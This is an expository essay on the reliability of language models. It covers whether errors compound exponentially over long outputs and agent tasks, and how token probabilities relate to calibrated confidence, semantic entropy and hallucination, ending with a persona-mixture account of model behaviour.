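Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, called independence "a very strong assumption" but still described the drift as exponential.

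The chain rule gives a version of the formula that needs none of these assumptions. The probability that n tokens contain no error is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where hₜ is the probability that token t is wrong when all earlier tokens are right. Statisticians who study how long things last call this the hazard. The product equals (1 − e)ⁿ if the hazard is e at every token.

An average error rate can be a poor guide to the hazard. Suppose a model never errs on half of all prompts and errs with probability 0.002 per token on the other half. The average error rate at the first token is again 0.001, but 57% of responses are correct at 1,000 tokens and 50% at 10,000. The overall hazard falls with length, even though it is constant for each prompt, because nearly all responses still correct after 10,000 tokens are to prompts on which the model never errs.

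Error rates can also differ between tokens of the same response. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separates key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. If the rest almost never go wrong, a response with k key tokens is correct with probability about (1 − e_key)ᵏ, so its reliability depends on how k grows with the response's length. With an error rate of 0.01 per key token, a response of 10,000 tokens is correct 0.012% of the time if 900 of them are key tokens, and about 60% if 50 are.

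Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than the text, or to stop growing, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. They rely on a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but this doesn't show that k grows more slowly than the text. If that share stayed constant, k would grow in proportion to length, and the decay would still be exponential, only slower. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

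### Errors that later text can repair

A sampler never removes a token, but a model can write that its last step was wrong and do it again. Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a chain of two states, on track and off track. At each token, a response that is on track leaves the track with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, departures and returns balance. If s is the share of time on track, then s × e = (1 − s) × r, which gives

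s = r / (e + r)

Suppose a response that is on track has a 0.001 chance of going off track at each token (e), and one that is off track has a 0.05 chance of getting back on track at each token (r). Each time the response goes off track, it stays off track for 20 tokens on average. About 98% of its tokens are on track, whether it has 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

This 98% is the probability that the model is on track at a given token. The probability that a 10,000-token response contains no errors is still 0.005%, and such a response would contain about ten. For a mathematics problem where only the final answer counts, the model only needs to be on track at the end. But an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, may delete the wrong file, and later text cannot restore it.

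*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) allows for this with a third state, permanent failure, which a run can enter only after an error. If a run that is off track fails for good with probability 0.005 per token, and the other rates stay the same, the three models give these results:

| Tokens | No error so far | On track, if every error is repairable | Not yet failed, if some errors become permanent |
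|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 98.0% | 40.9% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 98.0% | 0.013% |

The last column also declines exponentially, but it halves about every 7,750 tokens instead of every 693. LeCun is right that the decline is exponential as long as some errors are permanent and the rates stay constant, but repair determines how steep it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that long-run survival in its model depends mainly on how quickly the agent detects and repairs errors.

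A single repair rate may be too simple. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses separate rates for two kinds of error. If an agent writes a malformed command, the software rejects it with an error message, but a valid command that does the wrong thing runs without one.

### Training on real text, generating from one's own

Teacher forcing gives a network no practice in continuing its own text, which is one reason to expect it to recover poorly from errors. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes it, every token after an error is predicted from text that contains the error, which shifts the next-token distribution away from the one the correct text would have given. The network may have had little training on such text, so the first mistake could make others more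 likely.

In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after ordinary fine-tuning on programming examples. They fed the model's own completions and the real ones into a frozen copy of the network and compared the average internal activations. The gap grew with completion length. They then trained the model on its own continuations, only eight tokens long, and rewarded those whose activations resembled the real text's. This narrowed the gap at every length they tested.

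They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests. Accuracy rose, but the gap became wider than in the original model. A model can therefore drift away from real text while getting more answers right. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* had made a similar objection to LeCun, arguing that text outside the training distribution need not be false or incoherent.

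### Do a model's own mistakes cause more mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common words with a number for each. At every turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

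Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall was not simply the effect of carrying a wrong total forward.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it has the same origin as a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, since in both cases the network computes a likely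 continuation of the context.

Self-conditioning violates independence, but it begins only after the first error, so it can't change the probability of a run with no errors. It therefore doesn't affect LeCun's formula, though it does weaken the argument that models can repair their errors. Agents show a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, a tool call that departed from the usual sequence was associated with a 22.7-point increase in deviation at the next call, after controlling for the model and the task.

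Written reasoning removed the effect in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning made these models less likely to continue a pattern, and because their context no longer held the reasoning from earlier turns. Telling the other models to check their answers did not fully remove the effect.

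The researchers also measured how many additions a model could complete within a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, completed no more than six. Among models that reasoned first, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the error rate were constant and no error could be repaired, GPT-5's result would require about one error in 10,000 steps.

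Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from LeCun's assumptions. If each step is correct with probability p, a model can complete about ln s / ln p steps with success rate s. For s = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of steps from 69 to 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

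### Is the decline exponential?

How accuracy changes with length depends on the task. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used repetitive tasks with one correct output. Accuracy on whole sequences stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than exponentially. In their preferred equation, the error rate rises with the length of the sequence. These results are evidence against a constant error rate, and suggest that long responses are less reliable than a constant rate would predict.

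*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, found that an exponential curve with a single error rate fitted accuracy in all three of its domains, explaining more than 90% of the variation in two of them. The paper warns that real decay should be faster, because an error corrupts everything after it. But it defines step accuracy as the chance of a correct step when the previous state is correct, so errors that follow a first error don't affect it.

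*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on each segment of a long workflow separately and then on several segments in a row. If segments failed independently, the success rate for the whole chain would be the product of the segments' success rates, but agents completed chains more often than that. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checked only the end result and the earlier steps it depended on. Agents that handled the early segments of a workflow also tended to handle the later ones. This is the same dependence as in the example of easy and hard prompts, and it makes long runs more reliable than average error rates suggest.

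A good exponential fit on one benchmark shows that a constant error rate can describe that task. But on other tasks, the rate may rise with length or depend on which part of the work comes next.

### Tasks measured in human time

The research organisation METR measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of a task's length. The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and the horizon for 80% success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the horizon for 50%. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 80% horizons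 in METR's data were shorter than Ord's proposal predicts, between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/a)ᵏ), to METR's data. In this formula, t is the length of the task, a sets the scale, and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. The fitted value of k was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans, so Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task continues.

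Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow. If tasks differ in difficulty, the overall hazard can fall even when the hazard within each task is constant, as with the easy and hard prompts. Any of the usual horizon curves is also consistent with a hazard that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, so the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length. A rising hazard gives a smaller shift and a falling hazard a larger one. None of the models that Zhao analysed had a 95% interval for the shift entirely above one doubling, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the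 intervals were entirely below one doubling, which suggests a rising hazard.

That would mean a rising hazard for these five, but the result is fragile. In the later release, counting only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models had an interval below one. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. Even if the estimate is right, the reason may be that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

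Agents can now finish much longer tasks than before. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. By December, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a run has 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, e in LeCun's formula must be about 0.000007. No single success rate can refute the formula, because a small enough e will match it. But if e can be this small, the formula no longer implies that agents can't finish long tasks.

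High reliability is harder to assess. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord points out that the task length at which they predict 99% success is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's.

### A language model as a Markov chain

A different argument uses next-token probabilities to draw conclusions about text that never ends. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. They take the whole context as the state because the next token depends on all of it. The chain can move from "the cat" to "the cat sat" but not to "a dog sat", and the probability of each possible move is the model's probability for the token it adds.

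Let T be the size of the vocabulary and K the context window, the largest number of tokens the network accepts. There are T + T² + … + Tᴷ states, or about Tᴷ. In a revised version of their paper, Zekri and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible moves. The description fits any model with a fixed vocabulary and window, whatever the network computes between one state and the next. This matters when critics use the description to argue that models don't reason.

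Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, and the chain never returns to a shorter context. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any full window can turn into any other within K steps. Zekri and colleagues use this to prove that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over contexts that stays the same after another step. The chain approaches this distribution from every starting point, so the prompt eventually stops affecting which contexts are likely.

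They also give a limit on how long this takes. Let ε be the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in exactly K steps. After n steps, with n at least K, the probability of any context differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. For a real model, ε is unimaginably small. The probabilities of reaching each of the Tᴷ full windows add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1/Tᴷ. With GPT-3's vocabulary and window, the limit stays close to 1 until the number of tokens has more than 9,000 digits. Zekri and colleagues plotted it for three real language models with ε set to 10⁻⁶, which is far higher than these models allow. Actual convergence may be much faster than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

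The researchers trained a tiny model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens, so the chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The training text was 40 digits long, with each digit 0 if the sum of the previous three was even and 1 if it was odd. The chain converged in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps.

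The rule helps to explain this. It divides the eight full windows into four separate loops: all zeros, all ones, alternating digits, and 0011 repeated. A text that follows the rule never leaves the loop it starts in, so in this example the chain converges, losing its dependence on its starting point, only by accumulating errors, which are digits that break the rule. A higher temperature makes these errors more probable.

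Zekri and colleagues suggest that a language model should fall into a loop of repetitions once it reaches the stationary distribution described by their theorem. This doesn't follow, because a stationary distribution fixes how often each context occurs, and the text can still keep varying. A series of fair coin tosses is stationary from the start and never settles into a loop. Greedy decoding does lead to loops if it continues for long enough, because a finite chain with no randomness must return to an earlier context and then repeat itself. But the theorem doesn't apply to greedy decoding, because it gives every token except one a probability of zero.

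They also suggest that a high temperature makes text incoherent by speeding up convergence. The toy model fits this account, but a high temperature also makes unlikely tokens more probable from the first step, long before any convergence.

### What the theorem means for a single answer

The theorem has little bearing on an assistant that answers a question and stops. The exponent in the bound is zero until the text is twice as long as the context window, so up to that point the bound is 1, which holds for any two probabilities. Current windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, and most answers are a few hundred or a few thousand tokens long.

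An assistant's response also ends when the sampler picks the end token, whereas the chain in the theorem runs forever. If each finished response counts as a separate state that the chain cannot leave, the long-run behaviour is quite different. The chain ends in each of these states with the probability that the model gives that response, which depends on the prompt. For the question about *The Origin of Species*, the model finishes with the response "Charles Darwin" with probability 0.684, and a different question would lead to different final responses.

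In a longer conversation, the user adds text after each answer, and an agent receives the results of its tool calls. This text doesn't come from the model's next-token distribution, so the model's transition probabilities alone no longer determine how the text continues. A program's error message, for example, can help an agent correct a mistake, and the closed chain leaves out this kind of repair.

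## When does a probability over words express confidence in an answer?

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, so measuring a model's confidence in an answer first requires deciding which responses give the same answer.

### From strings to answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write the decision as a function B, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns an answer. The probability of answer k is then

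P(k | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every response y for which B(x, y) = k

Suppose a model responds to a question about the capital of France as follows:

| Response | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.30 | Lyon |
| Paris | 0.25 | Paris |
| It is Paris | 0.20 | Paris |
| Paris, France | 0.15 | Paris |
| Marseille | 0.10 | Marseille |

Paris has a total probability of 0.60, twice that of Lyon, although "Lyon" is the likeliest single string.

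Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and showed how it distorts multiple-choice tests, where researchers often compare the probabilities of the listed options. In one question, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but the order reversed when the first option was written as "U.S. of A."

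One way to correct for a phrase's rarity is to divide its probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a common-sense test from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on an easy science test from 73.5% to 63.3%. The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of a phrase, not the probability of the answer.

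*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the competition can't change the model's choice if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, and unlisted strings have the other 0.20, the first option would still be more probable even if the whole 0.20 belonged to synonyms of the second.

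Rewording the prompt can also move probability between phrases that express the same answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses patients. One prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of answering that the patient needs urgent care stays at 0.60. Dixon also puts responses that express none of the listed answers in a separate category, so that their probability stays visible.

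### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one outcome has all the probability. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed computing entropy over meanings instead of strings. In its example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second response were "Rome". Merging the two Paris responses gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33.

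Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test for answers that a model is making up. It works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question, at temperature 1 with some truncation.
2. Ask a second language model whether one answer entails another, given the question, and then whether the reverse holds. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, but as a reply to this question it entails "The capital of France is Paris".
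3. Add up the probabilities within each cluster, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy.

If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster can be used instead. For example, seven answers of Paris and three of Lyon give an entropy of 0.61. In the main version, the researchers use the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, so that long answers don't look uncertain just because of their length. They admit that this has little theoretical justification. Averaging also means that the cluster totals are no longer true probabilities from the response distribution, so they need rescaling.

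Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six chat or instruction-tuned models. They scored it by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, a measure called AUROC. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over token sequences, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The improvement is large, but the right answer still has the higher semantic entropy in about one pair in five.

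The result depends on the clustering. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The second model put these in different clusters, so a correct answer looked uncertain. Whether the two dates are the same answer depends on why someone is asking, so no general rule for mapping responses to answers can settle it.

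### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Semantic entropy detects disagreement between samples. It is zero when a model gives the same answer ten times, whether that answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues use it only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model has learned consistently from its training data.

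The excluded group can be large. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of wrongly answered queries whose sampled responses all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Token probabilities still helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones in these single-cluster cases. On six of seven datasets, the median token-level uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers had lower uncertainty than the median right answer.

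*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors stubborn hallucinations and looks for signs of them inside the network. They also seem harder to fix. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorted errors by whether they persisted when the prompt changed, and found that existing methods corrected the persistent ones much less often. (Confusingly, it uses "confabulation" for the persistent errors, the reverse of Farquhar's usage.)

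*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this limitation of semantic entropy. Semantic entropy describes the spread of answers under one model. It leaves out uncertainty about the model itself, such as whether another network that fits the training data equally well would answer differently. Drawing more samples from the same network can't reveal this second kind of uncertainty.

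### What a 70% can mean

Suppose a program reports that a model gives "Paris" a probability of 70%. If this is the probability of that exact string and the other 30% belongs to "It is Paris", the model varies only in its wording. If the 70% includes every way of naming Paris and the other 30% belongs to Lyon, the model's probability is split between two answers.

Even then, the number may not be the chance that the answer is right. Training pulls a base model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, and Holtzman and colleagues note that these frequencies reflect what people are likely to write on websites that are easy to collect. If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular misconception, a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly will give the misconception a probability of 0.7 and the correct answer at most 0.3.

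In a controlled experiment, Dixon gave two OpenAI models evidence about which of three states held, and could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. The entropy of the models' raw probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct ones (−0.001). After Dixon fitted a correction on 240 scenarios with known probabilities, the correlation was 0.742. The raw probabilities contained information about the states, but they did not directly show the right degree of uncertainty.

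### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated on a set of questions if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated. Even when a model is calibrated, its confidence may not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on half of all questions and gives every answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

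Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration using the meaning of answers rather than their exact wording. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, grouped them by answer, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models of about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, in more than 650 experiments. Base models that answered directly were almost all well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or in a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones.

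The training loss is not defined over meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of how training could still calibrate a model's confidence in them. They start from a model that is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60%. It could lower its loss by moving probability away from every phrasing of its most likely answer. With two possible answers, reducing its confidence to 60% would lower the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss, and they assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

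An adjustment is easy if the network can already estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up saying Paris. That estimate is a sum over possible continuations, of the kind an exact next-token probability contains. The researchers tested the idea by training a small add-on to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on succeeded, the model tended to be well calibrated. Parts of the argument are still unproven, but the experimental results matched its predictions.

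Base models lose calibration when they reason in writing before answering, since they often can't predict their answer before working it out. On mathematics questions, reasoning first made them underconfident. The probability of an answer becomes the sum over all chains of reasoning that lead to it, and many chains go wrong in different ways. If 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the measured confidence is 60%, which is too low when the most common answer is nearly always right.

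Reinforcement learning can break calibration, because it replaces the training loss that produced it. The best-known early evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which show calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. Afterwards, the match was much worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints both plots.

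Optimizing a reward with a KL penalty can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions where option A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40%. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. With a KL penalty toward the calibrated model and a coefficient β of 0.1, the formula for the optimal distribution gives A a probability of 0.92, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

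Newer measurements are consistent with this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example responses with the ordinary cross-entropy loss were fairly well calibrated. The third, which developers had also trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was badly miscalibrated. Across their experiments, post-trained models were often overconfident, although some that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on the easier mathematics set. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was phrased.

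Miscalibrated confidence can still help rank answers by how likely they are to be right. A model might be right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.99 and 50% of the time when it is 0.95. Both numbers are too high, but the higher one still goes with the more accurate answers. This is why semantic entropy can work on chat models when measured by AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

If a model's higher-confidence answers are more often correct, its confidence values can be adjusted to match its accuracy. *BAS* (2026) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by fitting a non-decreasing curve that maps confidence to accuracy. The average gap between the two typically fell from 60–90 percentage points to a few points. Fitting the curve requires questions with known answers that resemble those the model will face in use. *BaseCal* (2026) instead uses the better-calibrated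 base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, and *CALIBER* (2026) adds a reward for accurate confidence to the reward for correct answers during training.

### The first token and the written answer

On multiple-choice tests, researchers often save time by looking only at the first token. They take the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to 1. This works well for a base model with a suitable prompt, because the letter is practically the whole response, but a chat model may begin with "The" or "Sure" instead.

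Suppose the answer letters A, B, C and D have first-token probabilities of 0.030, 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives A 60%, but that figure covers only the 5% of responses that start with one of the letters. The other 95% start with a word, and if four fifths of them go on to choose B, the model's actual probability of answering B is about 0.77.

In 2024, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models' first-token probabilities with their written answers to multiple-choice questions. For the worst models, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in more than 60% of cases.

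Dixon proves a bound that shows when such a shortcut is safe. Let m be the probability that a response expresses one of the listed answers, and e the probability that the researcher has missed, misassigned or miscalculated. If e is smaller than m, the absolute errors in the final answer probabilities add up to at most 2e/m. When e is 0.03, this bound is 0.075 if m is 0.8, but 0.30 if m is 0.2. In the example with the letters, m is 1 because every response eventually names an option, and e is 0.95 because the shortcut misses that much of the probability. The bound is then 1.9, which guarantees almost nothing because the total error can never exceed 2.

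### Confidence that a model states in words

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. The model generates a reply such as "70%" from its next-token distribution, like any other text, and nothing in softmax or the chain rule makes that figure equal the summed probability of the answer. A model could give Paris a total probability of 0.95 and then print "70%", or give it 0.70 and print "95%".

Dixon compared the two kinds of confidence on 200 short texts about financial markets, which the models had to classify as pointing towards risk-taking, away from it, both ways, or not clearly either way. Classifications based on the summed probabilities of phrases matched manually checked labels 88.5% of the time, against 81.5% for those based on the probabilities that the same model wrote out. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1 to 13 percentage points. The summed probabilities also did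 better on two scores that penalise misplaced confidence.

However, an earlier study by Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) found that several chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. Reinforcement learning had distorted the token probabilities, and asking the models to state their confidence as a number partly avoided the distortion. Neither source of confidence is better in general, and a comparison on one model and one task is weak evidence about other models and tasks.

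Stated confidence tends to be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions one proposed reason, that models imitate how people express certainty, and presents evidence for another, that instruction-tuned models are particularly overconfident when they assess their own answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), they are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user. The evidence for the answer is the same in both cases, so stated confidence partly depends on whose turn the answer appeared in.

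### Must a calibrated text predictor make errors?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that calibration leads base models to state falsehoods readily. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a large corpus are about people whose birthday appears there only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people who are not in the corpus. A model that matches the distribution of such text must produce statements about unfamiliar people about 20% of the time. It has no way to find their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements are false.

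Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 0.2, w at 364 and N at 100 million, the limit is 0.18 − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the formula gives no information.

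The proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above a threshold. Generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so a model that can't tell them apart must generate some false ones. The proof would apply equally to a system that produced whole documents at once instead of one token at a time.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements, which favours the model, since real text would add errors of its own. It also assumes that prompts follow the same distribution in training and in use, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Calibration has a narrower meaning here than in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, because it compares the model with its training text and does not measure how confident the model is in an answer. δ is the difference between the share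 of training texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold and the same share among texts that the model generates. If the shares differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so ordinary training should make δ small.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. False statements rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and, in some cases, halved the number of false statements, as the theorem suggests.

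Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, though others have claimed that no language model can avoid hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that any computable model must disagree with some computable version of the truth on some input. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would model ordinary text very poorly, with a large δ.

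A calibrated model can represent its uncertainty accurately and still give a false answer. If it doesn't know which of 365 dates is correct, a probability of 1/365 for each represents its ignorance accurately. But the sampler then picks one date, which is probably wrong, and the response states it without qualification. A system that checked the date's probability first could decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues blame testing for how often chatbots guess instead of abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. They developed this part of the argument in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points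 for a wrong answer. With t at 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the expected score is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, so it is better to abstain. A model that is 95% confident but only 70% accurate would still answer at this threshold, losing 2 points on average each time.

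## How is a model's character described as a mixture of personas?

The probability of an answer adds up all the ways of wording it. A similar sum can run over writers. A tax lawyer, a bored teenager and the villain of a novel would reply differently to the same question, and a model's training text contains writing like all three, mostly without labels. A persona is a character, with traits and habits of speech, that a text can express. Treating the persona as a latent variable k gives

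p(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) × p(y | x, k)

where p(k | x) is the weight of persona k given the context x, and p(y | x, k) is the probability that this persona would respond with y. The weights add up to 1. The unsigned note from Ann or Ben was a mixture of this kind, with two writers.

### How the context shifts the weights

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each persona after the context:

p(k | x) = p(k) × p(x | k) / Σⱼ p(j) × p(x | j)

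Here p(k) is the persona's weight before any text, and p(x | k) is the probability that the persona would produce the context x. Suppose there are two personas, a careful expert and a careless one. The careless one starts with a weight of 2%, so its odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. If each sentence in the context is three times as likely under the careless persona, each one multiplies these odds by 3. Suppose also that the careless persona invents a source in half of its responses and the careful one in 1%.

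| Sentences in the context | Odds of the careless persona | Its weight | Probability of an invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 36% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.65 | 62% | 32% |
| 6 | 14.9 | 94% | 47% |

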